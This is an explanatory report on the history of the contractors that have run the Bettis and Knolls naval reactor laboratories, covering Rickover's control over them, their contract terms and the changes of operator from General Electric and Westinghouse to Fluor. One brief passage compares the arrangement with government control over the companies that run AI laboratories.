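# The companies that run the Bettis and Knolls naval reactor laboratories, 1948 to the present

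## What are Bettis and Knolls, and who owns, directs and runs them?

The Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory, near Pittsburgh, and the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory, near Schenectady, New York, design the nuclear reactors for the US Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. Heat from these compact reactors makes steam, which drives the ship and its generators. The reactors need no air and very little refuelling, so a nuclear submarine can stay under water for months.

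The US government owns both laboratories, and private companies run them. Westinghouse ran Bettis and General Electric ran Knolls from the 1940s until the 1990s. Martin Marietta, Lockheed Martin and Bechtel each later ran one or both laboratories. Since October 2018, a subsidiary of Fluor, an engineering and construction company, has run both. The same government office, Naval Reactors, has directed the naval work under all these companies.

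### The laboratories and their other sites

Bettis and Knolls divide the work by class of ship, according to *Naval Nuclear Laboratory* from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that handles nuclear weapons and naval reactors. Bettis leads the design of the reactor plant for the Ford class, the newest aircraft carriers, and supports the older Nimitz-class carriers and the Seawolf-class attack submarines. Knolls leads on the Virginia-class attack submarines and the Columbia class, the next ballistic-missile submarines.

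Neither laboratory builds the reactors that go to sea. Private manufacturers make the heavy parts, and two private shipyards build the ships. According to NNSA's *Powering the Navy*, the heavy parts take four to eight years to machine, weld and test. Bechtel Plant Machinery, Inc. buys the main components and checks their quality. It is a different company from the Bechtel company that ran the laboratories until 2018, and NNSA still names it as the programme's contractor for components.

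The group's other two sites are the Kenneth A. Kesselring Site in West Milton, New York, and the Naval Reactors Facility, on the grounds of the Idaho National Laboratory. Kesselring has land-based prototypes, which are complete propulsion plants where engineers test designs and sailors learn to run a reactor. More than 50,000 sailors have trained there since 1955, according to the Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Kenneth A. Kesselring Site*, and one prototype, S8G, still operates. The Naval Reactors Facility also had prototypes, and nearly 40,000 Navy personnel trained on them before that work stopped in 1995. Its staff now receive spent fuel from the fleet, examine it and prepare it for storage, according to the Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Naval Reactors Facility (NRF)*. Their findings inform the design of new reactor cores. The first submarine core lasted about 62,000 miles, and NNSA says present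 cores last more than a million.

The four sites are now collectively called the Naval Nuclear Laboratory. NNSA counts nearly 8,000 staff at Bettis and Knolls combined.

### Owner, director and operator

Three parties share what a single company would do at an ordinary industrial laboratory.

The Department of Energy owns the Bettis and Knolls sites, as Naval Reactors (2018) stated when it announced the present contracts. The department was created in 1977 and inherited the sites. The Manhattan Engineer District, the Army organisation that built the atomic bomb, signed the first Knolls contract in 1946. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over that contract in 1947 and signed the first Bettis contract.

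Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy, directs the work. It is responsible for every aspect of naval nuclear propulsion under Executive Order 12344 of 1982, which Congress later wrote into law. Its director is also a deputy administrator of NNSA. By NNSA's account, a small headquarters staff makes all the major technical decisions on design, purchasing, operations, maintenance and training. Its engineers set the standards for the rest of the programme. Naval Reactors also has field offices at the laboratories, where its own government staff watch the work. NNSA describes this as "exacting control over all aspects of the Program", but that is the agency's own description and establishes only the office's formal authority.

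The operator is the company that runs a laboratory under contract and employs its staff. The current operator is Fluor Marine Propulsion, LLC, which Fluor Corporation created solely for this purpose and wholly owns. The distinction between operator and parent company matters because a laboratory can come under a new parent without a competition for the contract, and the same parent can put a new operator in place.

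An engineer at Knolls who wants to change the material of a reactor component works for Fluor Marine Propulsion, in a building that the Department of Energy owns. If the change is major, engineers at Naval Reactors headquarters decide whether to make it. Her managers at the company organise the work, hire the people and are responsible for the quality of the result, but they do not choose what the Navy's next reactor will be.

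The same division exists at the Idaho site. In May 2023, Gil Pratt managed the Idaho branch office of Naval Reactors, and Craig Blakely was site director of the facility itself. Both are named on the title page of *The Naval Reactors Perspective*, the programme's briefing that month to Idaho's state commission on nuclear energy (Pratt and Blakely, 2023).

The usual name for this arrangement is a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, and the Department of Energy runs most of its large laboratories this way. The company works under a management and operating contract. Federal procurement rules reserve that term for agreements to operate, maintain or support a research, development, production or testing establishment that the government owns or controls and that works wholly or mainly on a major programme of the contracting agency. The contract runs for years at a time, and the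 government reimburses the operator's costs and pays it a fee.

Such a contract differs from an ordinary purchase because the buyer cannot specify the product in advance. *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), the official history of the programme's first years, reports that in 1949 nobody yet knew which tasks a submarine reactor would require of Bettis. James Ramey, a lawyer for the Atomic Energy Commission, therefore proposed broad language about cooperation instead of a full list of each side's obligations. Such loose wording leaves many decisions to whoever gives the daily instructions. Under this kind of contract, the government pays the company to run an institution, and the land, buildings and equipment stay in place when the company leaves.

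### Why the operator holds two contracts

Fluor Marine Propulsion has a management and operating contract with the Department of Energy and a second contract with Naval Sea Systems Command, the Navy's organisation for building and maintaining ships. Bechtel held the same two contracts before Fluor. Naval Reactors estimated that Fluor's contracts would together be worth about $30 billion over ten years if the government used every option to extend them.

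The likeliest reason for the second contract is money. Congress votes funds to the Navy and to the Department of Energy separately, and Naval Reactors belongs to both. A change to the Navy contract in June 2026, worth $1.03 billion, gives an idea of what the Navy's side pays for. As ExchangeMonitor's *Fluor Marine Propulsion receives $1.03 billion mod for Naval Nuclear Lab* (2026) reports, the Navy committed about $233 million at once:

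| Source of the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Navy operations and maintenance | $130.5 million |
| Funds from outside congressional appropriations | $54.5 million |
| Navy shipbuilding and conversion | $48 million |
| Navy research and development | $50,000 |

More than half of the sum came from the account for keeping the existing fleet running, a fifth from the account for new ships, and almost none from research accounts. This fits a division in which the Navy contract covers the laboratories' services to ships, while the Department of Energy contract covers research and the upkeep of the sites. But one modification is weak evidence of a general pattern, and the mix may differ from year to year.

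The double arrangement dates from early 1949, when Captain Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who built up the programme, came to hold posts in both the Navy's Bureau of Ships and the Atomic Energy Commission. The Navy had tried to get an independent organisation in which it would share authority with the Commission, but the Commission had insisted on undivided responsibility for anything involving nuclear power. Hewlett and Duncan treat the two posts as the way round that impasse. The present office still has one director, who reports to both the naval and the civilian side.

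In practice, Naval Reactors treats the two contracts as a pair. Bechtel's contracts both expired on 30 September 2018, and Naval Reactors awarded both new ones to the same company. Splitting them would have put two companies in charge of one staff in the same buildings.

### When the laboratories began

Published founding dates for Bettis differ because some writers count from the start of the work in 1948 and others from 1949, when the laboratory got its present site and full contract. Westinghouse signed a letter contract, a short preliminary agreement that lets work start, with the Atomic Energy Commission on 10 December 1948. Six days later Charles Weaver, who headed the company's new atomic power division, asked for approval to use a disused airport called Bettis Field. The Commission agreed in January 1949, and the full contract followed on 15 July.

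The Naval Nuclear Laboratory's short history, *Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory*, says that Westinghouse "purchased the land and began operations" in 1948. That purchase date is hard to reconcile with Hewlett and Duncan, who worked from the Commission's files and place the approval of the site in January. The short history probably treats the contract and the land purchase as one event.

The January agreement also let Westinghouse acquire the site under terms that would permit the government to buy it later. Government ownership seems a fixed part of the arrangement today, but the government did not fully own Bettis at first. It did supervise the laboratory from the start. The Commission opened a Pittsburgh office immediately after the letter contract, and the office's manager, Lawton Geiger, moved into the old airport buildings at the same time as Weaver.

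Knolls is older than Bettis, but it did not begin as a naval laboratory. In 1946 General Electric agreed to run the government's plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, in exchange for the promise of a nuclear laboratory at Schenectady. The Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory (KAPL)* describes the original mission as supporting Hanford in the chemical separation of plutonium and uranium. Hewlett and Duncan stress the company's hope of developing atomic power for civilian use. Both can be true, since the government and the company could have wanted the laboratory for different reasons. The West Milton site switched to naval propulsion in 1950, and the Naval Submarine League dates Knolls's absorption into the naval programme to the period 1950–1955. When Naval Reactors speaks of laboratories that have served the nation "since 1946", it is counting from the Hanford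 agreement.

### The operators since 1946

| Laboratory | Operator | Parent company | Start | End | How the operator came in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knolls | General Electric | None | 1946 | 1993 | Founding contract |
| Bettis | Westinghouse | None | 10 December 1948 | 1998 | Founding contract |
| Knolls | Martin Marietta subsidiary | Martin Marietta | 1993 | 1995 | Corporate sale: Martin Marietta bought General Electric's aerospace business |
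| Knolls | KAPL, Inc. | Lockheed Martin | 1995 | 2008 | Corporate merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta |
| Bettis | Bechtel Bettis, Inc. | Bechtel | 1998 | 2008 | New contract award |
| Both | Bechtel Marine Propulsion Corporation | Bechtel | 2008 | 30 September 2018 | New contract covering both laboratories |
| Both | Fluor Marine Propulsion, LLC | Fluor | 1 October 2018 | Still in place | Open competition |

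For changes between 1993 and 2008, the table gives the year of the sale or contract, but the new company may have started work some months later. Naval Reactors, for example, announced its choice of Fluor in July 2018, and Fluor took charge in October. Bechtel's combined contract existed by 8 December 2008, the date NNSA lists for its first modification.

Knolls has had five parent companies and Bettis has had three. Knolls got new parent companies in 1993 and 1995 through corporate acquisitions and mergers, without the government choosing them from a field of bidders. In 2018 the government did choose the new parent company from a field of bidders. At Bettis in 2008, the operator changed but the parent company stayed the same, which made that changeover (the replacement of one operator by another, including the handover period) by far the mildest in the series.

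A change of company may affect the government's control of the laboratories. Control here means who settles technical questions, who approves spending and senior appointments, and whether the government can remove a company without stopping the work. On one view, a change makes little difference, because Naval Reactors and the property stay and the operator can be replaced. On another, Naval Reactors depends on the knowledge of people whom the company hires, pays and promotes, so a changeover could weaken its control even if the contract terms stayed the same.

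Bettis and Knolls are useful for studying what happens when the company running a laboratory changes, because the company changed in several ways while the owner, the directing office and the kind of work stayed nearly the same. They are also a more favourable case than an AI laboratory would be. A government that wanted to replace the company running an AI laboratory would usually find that the company owned the laboratory, and it would have no counterpart to Naval Reactors already on the site. Since 1950 neither Bettis nor Knolls has done its naval work without Naval Reactors, so nobody has seen how a changeover there would go without that office.

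## How did Westinghouse and General Electric come to run the laboratories, and how were they controlled?

General Electric and Westinghouse both obtained their laboratories without a competition. General Electric got Knolls in 1946 through a bargain over a plutonium plant, about two years before Captain Rickover had a reactor project of his own. Westinghouse got Bettis in December 1948, after Rickover and his superiors had failed to settle terms with General Electric. Rickover could shape Westinghouse's job at Bettis almost before the company had hired anyone there, but at Knolls he had to win staff and money away from work that General Electric and the Atomic Energy Commission both preferred.

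### Two suppliers the Navy already knew

No nuclear industry existed in 1946, so the choice of companies was narrow. That April the Manhattan Project invited large firms to lend engineers to its laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where it hoped to build a first power reactor. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1970), the Navy took part, along with the electrical manufacturers General Electric, Westinghouse and Allis-Chalmers. Rickover arrived in June. A year later he estimated that the country had no more than 75 engineers trained in nuclear technology, a fifth of them by the Navy's own programme.

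Rickover knew Westinghouse and General Electric from the war, when he ran the electrical section of the Bureau of Ships, the Navy office that designed and bought ships. Most sections of the bureau left design to officers in the field and handled only contracts, inspections and schedules. As Hewlett and Duncan describe it, Rickover kept a design staff in Washington. His engineers worked out the equipment with the manufacturers, and he then made the manufacturers follow the specifications exactly. Companies trusted him enough to start a job on his word, before they had even a letter contract. He later dealt with the reactor laboratories in much the same way.

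Westinghouse had a new president in 1946, Gwilym Price, a lawyer and banker who knew very little about atomic energy. A conversation with Rickover that May largely convinced him that the company could not stay out of the field. General Electric, a larger company with one of the few big research laboratories in American industry, needed no persuading. By May its engineers had already proposed a study of a nuclear-powered destroyer.

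### What General Electric wanted from Knolls

The Hanford bargain shaped General Electric's dealings with the government for the next four years. It gave the company a claim on federal money for a laboratory whose purpose the company had helped choose, and the company was mainly interested in electric power for civilian customers. The bargain also gave General Electric leverage, because the Commission needed Hanford's plutonium for weapons and depended on the company to run and rebuild the plant.

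The main project at Knolls was a power breeder, a reactor that would generate electricity while producing more fuel than it used. General Electric did its naval work elsewhere in the company, at the general engineering and consulting laboratory, where a small group studied a destroyer reactor cooled by liquid metal. In mid-1947 the Navy committed more than $2 million over two years to the heat-transfer equipment, under the name Project Genie. The Commission, which alone could pay for work on the reactor itself, offered up to $30,000 for the year on condition that General Electric halve the staff, which left two engineers.

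### How the first submarine contract went to Westinghouse

In the spring of 1948 Admiral Earle Mills, the chief of the Bureau of Ships, went with Rickover directly to General Electric about a submarine reactor. Mills wanted at least two companies working in parallel, so that they would compete and the Navy would have an alternative if one failed. Harry Winne, General Electric's vice-president for engineering, was interested enough to suggest dropping the breeder if the Commission had changed its priorities. Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, called Winne to Washington the next day and told him that Hanford still came first and the breeder second.

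In a letter of 3 June, Winne wrote that General Electric did not have the people to develop both reactors at once. He argued that most of the breeder research would help with a later submarine reactor, and that switching away from the breeder would damage morale among the Knolls scientists, who saw it as a way to demonstrate peaceful uses of atomic energy. He also admitted, but did not press, the company's worry that a submarine reactor might be too novel to build at West Milton, the nearby site it had picked for the breeder. Knolls could then end up with no experimental reactor. On 23 July Wilson told Winne to move as much of the naval effort as possible to the breeder.

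Rickover drafted the Navy's reply, and Mills signed it on 2 August. In it, the Navy saw "no reasonable hope" that the Commission's methods would produce a nuclear submarine in the time defence required, and threatened to negotiate with industry alone if the Commission would not act. Legally, the threat was close to a bluff, because the Atomic Energy Act gave the Commission exclusive authority over nuclear research and development. But within two days Rickover also got the Secretary of the Navy to sign a letter forwarding the protest to the Secretary of Defense. Donald Carpenter, an industrial executive who chaired the committee linking the Commission and the armed forces, then worked out a compromise in which the Commission and the Navy would approach General Electric together, and the Commission would open discussions with Westinghouse.

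The approach to General Electric failed in September, and this time the Navy backed away. Winne now said the company wanted to build a submarine reactor, but only one that used intermediate-speed neutrons. Knolls had been studying that type for the breeder, and Winne estimated that his people would need a year to become equally competent with slow neutrons. Rickover objected that an intermediate reactor needed far more uranium 235, which was extremely scarce. The fuel for one or two intermediate reactors might run as many as six slow-neutron ones. He also suspected that the company knew its reactor would not breed well and wanted the Navy to rescue the investment, and he warned Mills against a partnership in a "white elephant".

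Westinghouse got the first submarine contract, although the Navy had treated it as less qualified than General Electric. To win over the Commission, Rickover had used a promise from George Bucher, who chaired Westinghouse's planning committee, to send six engineers to General Electric for a year of nuclear training and to create a separate department for the Navy's work. When Westinghouse could spare only two engineers, Rickover reminded Bucher of this, and Bucher agreed that the company could not back out. On 5 October Westinghouse announced an atomic power division, separate from all its other business, under Charles Weaver. Weaver was 34, had more background in sales than in engineering, and had worked with Rickover during the war as manager of the company's marine department.

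### The terms of the Westinghouse contract

The letter contract of 10 December 1948 committed Westinghouse to do the detailed engineering and build a complete propulsion plant on land, the Mark I, "within the shortest practicable time". At the same time, the company would develop later versions for submarines. The Commission would pay for offices, laboratories and workshops.

The contract also placed Argonne National Laboratory, the Commission's reactor centre near Chicago, between Rickover and Westinghouse. Argonne would supply the basic design and, as the Commission's agent, approve Westinghouse's working drawings. Argonne's director, Walter Zinn, had proposed this division of work. Rickover and Weaver worried that physicists would settle on a design that nobody could engineer for a ship, but they had little basis for objecting, because Argonne had designed at least six working reactors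 and Westinghouse had designed none.

The full contract of 15 July 1949 kept to these terms. James Ramey's loose wording about partnership covered the work itself, but the money terms were exact. Each year Westinghouse and the Commission estimated the operating costs for the year ahead, and the Commission worked out a fixed fee from a sliding schedule:

| Part of the year's estimated cost | Fee |
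|---|---|
| First $5 million | 5% |
| Next $5 million | 4% |
| Next $10 million | 3% |

For the financial year 1950 the estimate was $2,431,430 and the fee $121,570. On the same schedule, a budget of $20 million would have earned $750,000, or 3.75 per cent. The fee did not change with actual costs, because the law forbade contracts that paid a percentage of whatever the contractor spent. Westinghouse therefore gained nothing by overspending in a given year, though it could gain from a larger estimate for the next year if the Commission accepted it. The draft contract also allowed 5.1 per cent for general and administrative overhead, following Westinghouse's existing Navy contracts.

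Westinghouse's fee of about $120,000 was too small to explain why a company of its size reorganized for the work. Price feared that General Electric, which ran Hanford and Knolls, already had the lead in atomic energy. He wanted Navy contracts and a place in any future civilian market. Both companies later sold civil power reactors.

### Rickover's first year with Bettis

Hewlett and Duncan judged that the Westinghouse contract, though general, established Rickover's authority over the important technical decisions. Rickover believed that a contract guaranteed nothing unless it was enforced. He called himself the "customer", by which he meant someone entitled to inspect any part of the contractor's work and question anyone who did it.

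Rickover began by narrowing the job. Argonne planned to study several kinds of reactor until September 1949 before choosing one, and Weaver's plan for Bettis included a good deal of general science. Early in 1949 Rickover asked Argonne which type would be best if it had to choose immediately. Argonne's reply of 21 March, signed by Zinn, named a water-cooled reactor as the best choice on existing knowledge. From then on Argonne and Bettis had one reactor to engineer. The choice was risky because Argonne's own specialists wanted more study, and no other American company was both able and willing to start again on Rickover's schedule if water proved a mistake.

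His first management inspection of Bettis, in the early summer, went badly for Westinghouse. Weaver had no technical director and too little training for new staff, and he had authorised work before the necessary data had arrived from Argonne. He blamed poor contact with Argonne, with some justification. In July the Argonne group still had not settled the size of the reactor core, on which hundreds of other parts depended.

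Westinghouse had been running Bettis for less than a year when Rickover, the government's technical chief, went over Weaver's head in September to Latham Osborne, the company's senior operating vice-president. He complained that Weaver was asking for about twice as much money for research as for engineering, and that Bettis had no proper schedule. Many of the staff seemed reluctant to attend evening or weekend meetings. That month, with Rickover's approval, Weaver appointed a physicist, Charles Slack, as technical director.

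This pressure did not produce quick results. On 4 October Lawrence Hafstad, who headed reactor development at the Commission, considered giving Westinghouse the whole job but saw no sign that the company could do it. Rickover responded by forming a policy board of himself, Zinn and Weaver. Zinn chaired it, but Rickover's officer Raymond Dick wrote the minutes and followed up on the decisions. The board met seven times between November 1949 and April 1950. It made few decisions, and Rickover used it mainly to press Zinn and Weaver at the same time.

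Rickover also kept other officials from taking over parts of the operator's job. Leonard Johnston managed the Commission's testing station in Idaho, where the Mark I would be built, and he wanted to negotiate with local builders and unions for the whole site. Rickover refused because he could not hold Westinghouse responsible for a plant if someone else hired and supervised its builders. After two months of deadlock, Johnston received the title of the Commission's representative for the project, but in practice Lawton Geiger, the Commission's manager in Pittsburgh and a loyal ally of Rickover, acted for him. Westinghouse kept control of construction.

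The methods lasted. The foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), written by a submarine officer who had helped Rickover since the 1940s, describes how Rickover placed representatives in shipyards and manufacturing firms and required each to write him a weekly report that only he would read. The officer admires the results but reports that much of industry feared and hated Rickover for the power his contracts gave him.

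### How Rickover won part of Knolls

New physics measurements weakened General Electric's position before Rickover did. By early 1949 they had overturned the early assumptions about the company's reactor, and its leaders knew that the reactor had little chance of breeding fuel. Kenneth Kingdon, the technical director of Knolls, nevertheless sent the Commission a confident feasibility report in February, but it raised more doubts than it settled. In April a Knolls group proposed its own way to develop a nuclear submarine, which was to build a plant aboard a surface ship, run the machinery on an ordinary boiler, and add the reactor later. The group estimated that this would cost $54 million and take almost a decade. Rickover took the proposal as proof that Knolls had not begun to understand what he wanted.

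He could not insist, because the Commission would not risk a quarrel with the company that ran Hanford. In August 1949 the Commission reaffirmed the choice of West Milton for the breeder and released more money to prepare the site. But it made full construction depend on a new report, with firm cost estimates, by 15 February 1950.

Rickover used the interval to lobby General Electric. On 11 August he told Winne that the company needed a new project to keep its skilled staff busy, and that Westinghouse was already working on nuclear propulsion. Eleven days later Winne wrote to the Commission that staff would soon be available if the job came with more money. At a heated meeting in Schenectady on 30 August, Commission officials complained that no single senior person at General Electric was responsible for its atomic work. Guy Suits, the vice-president for research, replied that an organisation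 should be judged by its results and that Knolls was the best laboratory the Commission had.

General Electric agreed to move Project Genie to Knolls. This took the work off a Navy contract, which a rival design group in the Bureau of Ships supervised, and put it under the Atomic Energy Commission contract, where Rickover was in charge of it.

In November the Commission ranked General Electric's tasks in the order Hanford, the breeder, the submarine and general research, but this ranking did not last the winter. In February General Electric could submit only a summary report, without enough detail for a reliable evaluation, and Kingdon could not assure Rickover that the breeder would serve as a prototype for a ship. Winne made a last appeal on 17 March 1950, but Wilson declined to authorise construction of the breeder. Hewlett and Duncan judge that the main reason was the threat to plutonium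 production, so the decision helped Rickover but was based largely on priorities other than his own.

He did well to exploit it before anyone could reverse it. Four days later he assured Senator Brien McMahon, the chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, that dropping the breeder would not harm weapons production. On 3 April he and Hafstad calmed the congressmen who had hoped for civilian power. General Electric then proposed to keep about half of the technical staff at Knolls, roughly a hundred people, on work for Hanford and to move the rest from the breeder to the submarine. The Commission accepted on 12 April.

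Rickover now directed the technical side of the submarine work, but another branch of the Commission directed the laboratory's general programme. In June General Electric made Knolls independent of its corporate research laboratory and appointed William Milton, an electrical engineer with experience of Navy contracts, as general manager. Rickover approved of Milton's practical manner but wanted more of the company's engineers on the project. Milton pointed out that General Electric had to make a profit and that the submarine reactor was a non-profit venture.

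Naval Reactors began taking control of Knolls in April 1950, but the Naval Submarine League dates the completed transfer of the whole laboratory to 1955. The 1950 agreement led to a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which powered only one submarine, the Seawolf, before the Navy gave up on sodium.

### Was Bettis easier to direct because it was new?

Writers on the programme often say the two laboratories differed because Westinghouse created Bettis for the naval reactor, while Rickover had to convert Knolls to naval work. The difference was certainly large in 1950.

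| | Bettis | Knolls |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Naval reactor only | Naval reactor, support for Hanford, general reactor research |
| Place in the company | Separate division; Rickover could appeal to the president | Separate laboratory from June 1950, under the vice-president for research |
| Technical direction from the government | Rickover, with Argonne responsible for the basic design | Rickover for the submarine, other Commission offices for the rest |
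| Commission's local manager | Geiger, who left technical matters to Rickover | James Stewart, who did not |
| Parent company's hold over the Commission | Little | Hanford |

Only the first row follows directly from the purpose of the laboratory. The last row is unrelated to it, because even if General Electric had opened a brand-new naval laboratory in 1948, it would still have run Hanford, and the Commission would still have hesitated to press it. The companies also differed in attitude. General Electric had long kept its customers at a distance, while Price was anxious to catch up and believed Rickover was offering a chance Westinghouse dared not miss.

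Bettis was new, so it had no reactor programme for Rickover to displace, but it also had no experienced staff, and its work in 1949 was weak enough to alarm Hafstad. Rickover complained that the staff at both Bettis and Knolls leaned towards research when he wanted engineering. Bettis was simpler to direct because it had a single naval task and a parent company that wanted the work and had little to bargain with, but Rickover still had to supervise it closely.

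Rickover suggested that Hewlett and Duncan write their history, and they set out to define the principles of his approach. They had free access to the files, allowed him to correct only facts and security matters, and reported General Electric's arguments. But they describe the dispute largely from the government's side, and an account from inside the company might give more weight to its case for the breeder.

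### What the parent companies supplied

The parent companies did much more for the laboratories than employ their staff. Price gave Weaver authority to recruit from anywhere in Westinghouse, over the objections of managers who pointed out that the company made its profits on conventional products. Rickover offered to send his own staff to Pittsburgh to lecture senior management on atomic energy. Price attended, and many of his executives followed his example. Weaver looked for a site near the corporate research laboratories in East Pittsburgh with room for about 600 employees, and he organised Bettis like an ordinary Westinghouse operating division.

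General Electric's contribution was more research-based than Westinghouse's. Its consulting laboratory had worked on liquid metals for three years before the company moved that work to Knolls, and engineers there and in other departments knew how to build ships' machinery. Both companies had supplied the Navy with propulsion equipment for decades and knew what a pump or a turbine had to withstand at sea. This manufacturing experience was the main reason Mills preferred them to Argonne's physicists. Both companies later ran separate divisions that bought components for the programme.

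Rickover wanted these resources without the parent company's supervision. According to Hewlett and Duncan, by the end of 1950 the Westinghouse division had closer ties in many respects to his office in Washington than to its own headquarters a few miles away. The division still needed Westinghouse for recruits and general corporate services, but the government set its goals and specifications and gave it much of its criticism. A laboratory in that position would be easier to transfer to a different parent company, although nobody seems to have had that in mind at the time. General Electric found the same process harder to accept, because it was giving up control of part of its own organisation.

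### Half a century without a competition

General Electric ran Knolls for 47 years and Westinghouse ran Bettis for about 50, apparently without either facing a rival bidder. The evidence for this lack of competition is thinner than for the founding terms, because Hewlett and Duncan's history ends in 1962 and the inference rests mostly on the same two companies having stayed throughout. It fits the wider practice of the Atomic Energy Commission and its successors, which commonly extended such contracts without competition until the Department of Energy changed its policy in the 1990s.

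The form of the contract made renewal easy. A shipbuilding contract ends when the yard delivers the ship, but Bettis and Knolls had no final product to force a decision about renewal. The two sides could already reset the budget and the fee through the yearly estimate. The companies also dealt with the same official for most of the period, since Rickover stayed in charge until 1982.

There were few alternatives to Westinghouse and General Electric in the early years. In October 1948 Wilson expected to bring in a third company the next year, probably Allis-Chalmers, to develop a gas-cooled reactor. But by the summer of 1950 Rickover's group had dropped the gas-cooled submarine as an immediate aim, and so lost the most likely third operator. Each year Westinghouse and General Electric gained more staff with reactor experience, and other companies fell further behind.

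The government held no competition for the contracts, but it had two companies that watched each other. Rickover used the prospect of a naval project at Schenectady to draw Westinghouse in, and a year later he used Westinghouse's progress to draw General Electric in. This rivalry could improve both companies' work, but it did not test their costs or management against an outsider's offer. Rickover did not need to threaten either company with dismissal in the disputes that Hewlett and Duncan describe up to 1950. He relied on inspections, appeals to senior executives and his allies in Congress, and both companies were still running their laboratories when he retired.

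## Why did the founding companies leave in the 1990s, and who took over?

General Electric and Westinghouse, the founding companies, were both leaving the defence business. General Electric left Knolls by choice in April 1993, when it sold its aerospace business to Martin Marietta, a defence contractor. Westinghouse tried to keep Bettis but lost it in August 1998, when the government opened the laboratory's contracts to bidders for the first time and chose Bechtel.

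### How Knolls went with the aerospace sale

General Electric and Martin Marietta announced the $3.05 billion aerospace deal on 23 November 1992. According to The Seattle Times' *Aerospace -- Ge Sells Aerospace Unit* (1992), the purchase would nearly double Martin Marietta's yearly revenue, from $6.1 billion to about $11 billion. Martin Marietta wanted the satellite, radar and missile defence businesses. Its chairman, Norman Augustine, argued that defence budgets were falling and that the companies that merged early would survive. He added, according to Deseret News' *Martin Marietta Agrees to Buy GE Aerospace* (1992), "It's my hope that the government will be supportive." The sale fit General Electric's policy of keeping businesses that were first or second in their markets or could get there.

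Martin Marietta's shareholders approved the deal on 25 March 1993, and it closed in April, about five months after the announcement. General Electric took $1 billion of the price in Martin Marietta preferred stock, so it kept a financial interest in the company that now ran Knolls.

The new operator was a subsidiary called KAPL, Inc., after the laboratory's initials. Martin Marietta's annual report, *Form 10-K* (1994), lists KAPL, Inc. in the Services Group, alongside units that ran a computer centre for the Environmental Protection Agency and remote radar stations in Alaska. The whole group brought in about 4 per cent of the corporation's sales in 1993, so Knolls was too small a part of the deal to have been a reason for it.

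Knolls changed parent again two years later, when Martin Marietta merged with Lockheed, an aircraft and missile maker. The companies agreed to the merger on 29 August 1994 and completed it on 15 March 1995. In Lockheed Martin's merger document, the board presented the merger as a sensible step in the consolidation of the American aerospace industry. Both companies became wholly owned subsidiaries of Lockheed Martin, and KAPL, Inc. came with Martin Marietta. Martin Marietta's *Form 10-K* (1995) lists KAPL, Inc. in the Services Group for 1994, but the merged corporation organised its businesses into four new sectors.

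No other company could bid for Knolls in 1993 or 1995. The Department of Energy did select a new company in 1993 to run Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory that AT&T was giving up. It chose Martin Marietta, which acquired the shares of the existing operating company, Sandia Corporation, from AT&T and took charge that October. Within the same year, Martin Marietta also became the parent of Knolls by buying another company's aerospace business.

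### What the government had to agree to at Knolls

Federal law forbids a company to transfer its government contract to another company. Procurement rules make an exception when a buyer acquires all the assets used to perform the contract. The government may then sign a novation agreement, which puts the buyer in the old company's place under the same contract. The contracting officer, the only official who can change the contract, decides whether to sign.

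General Electric had run Knolls directly, without a subsidiary, so the 1993 sale should have needed an agreement of this kind. The evidence that the government gave one is indirect. Aviation Week's *KAPL, Inc* (1998) reports that the Navy added money to KAPL, Inc.'s contract N00024-91-C-4355 in October 1998. The "91" is the fiscal year, so the contract dates from General Electric's time, and KAPL, Inc. was still working under it seven years later, under a second new parent company. The Navy had evidently let the contract pass to the buyer, though the number doesn't show how closely anyone examined Martin Marietta first.

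The 1995 merger probably did not need even that consent. Under the same rules, a contract needs no novation when the contractor's owner changes but the contractor does not, and KAPL, Inc. remained the same company throughout. Unless the Knolls contract had a special clause on ownership, Naval Reactors could have objected to Lockheed Martin but had no power under the contract to block the merger. Federal competition authorities can review mergers of this size, but they consider the effect on markets, not who would best run a reactor laboratory.

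KAPL, Inc., which already operated Knolls, received new contracts in fiscal year 2000 from the Department of Energy (DE-AC12-00SN39357) and the Navy (N00024-00-C-4011, which appears in Defense Industry Daily's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Contracts Rise to $898.5M*). The new numbers mean that the government wrote new contracts instead of extending those it had signed with General Electric. They do not show whether other companies could bid, so it is uncertain whether Knolls had its first competition in 2000 or only in 2008, when Bechtel won both laboratories.

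### Westinghouse turns into a broadcaster

Westinghouse's exit from industry was more drastic than General Electric's. It had bought the CBS television and radio network in the mid-1990s and wanted to become a media company. According to papers filed with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, it first planned to move its industrial businesses, including the nuclear ones, into a separate public company.

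Westinghouse then decided to sell its industrial businesses one by one. By the time of its annual report for 1997, it had renamed itself CBS Corporation and moved its headquarters from Pittsburgh to New York. CBS told shareholders in the report that it had sold Thermo King, which made transport refrigeration, for $2.6 billion and had agreed to sell its power generation business to Siemens for $1.5 billion. It expected to sell the remaining industrial businesses, including one called Government Operations, during 1998.

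In June 1998 CBS agreed to sell its nuclear and government contracting units for $1.19 billion (Los Angeles Times, 1998). Morrison Knudsen, an Idaho engineering company, would own 60 per cent of the venture that bought them, and British Nuclear Fuels, which the British government owned, would own the other 40 per cent. Nuclear Engineering International listed naval nuclear technology among the government contracting unit's activities.

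If the government had simply renewed the Bettis contracts, the laboratory might have gone to whoever bought its parent's business, as Knolls did. The buyer would have been a venture in which a foreign state held a large minority share, and the United States restricts foreign ownership of companies that do classified work. The sale might also have excluded the naval business. NRC's *Application for Transfers and Amendments of Quality Assurance Program Approvals* (1998), dated that September, describes the sale as covering the nuclear and government businesses "with certain exceptions".

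### The first competition for Bettis

The Department of Energy and the Navy had already invited bids for Bettis when CBS announced that sale. The fullest account is GAO's 1998 decision, *Westinghouse Government and Environmental Services Company, Inc*. GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, is Congress's audit agency and also rules on complaints from companies that lose government competitions. The decision confirms that Westinghouse had run Bettis for 50 years without competing for the contract.

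GAO does not explain why the government ended that practice. The Department of Energy's wider move to competition in the 1990s could explain the change by itself. The CBS sale may have been another reason, because another uncontested contract in 1998 would have gone to a company that had told its shareholders it was leaving the business. The order of events fits both explanations.

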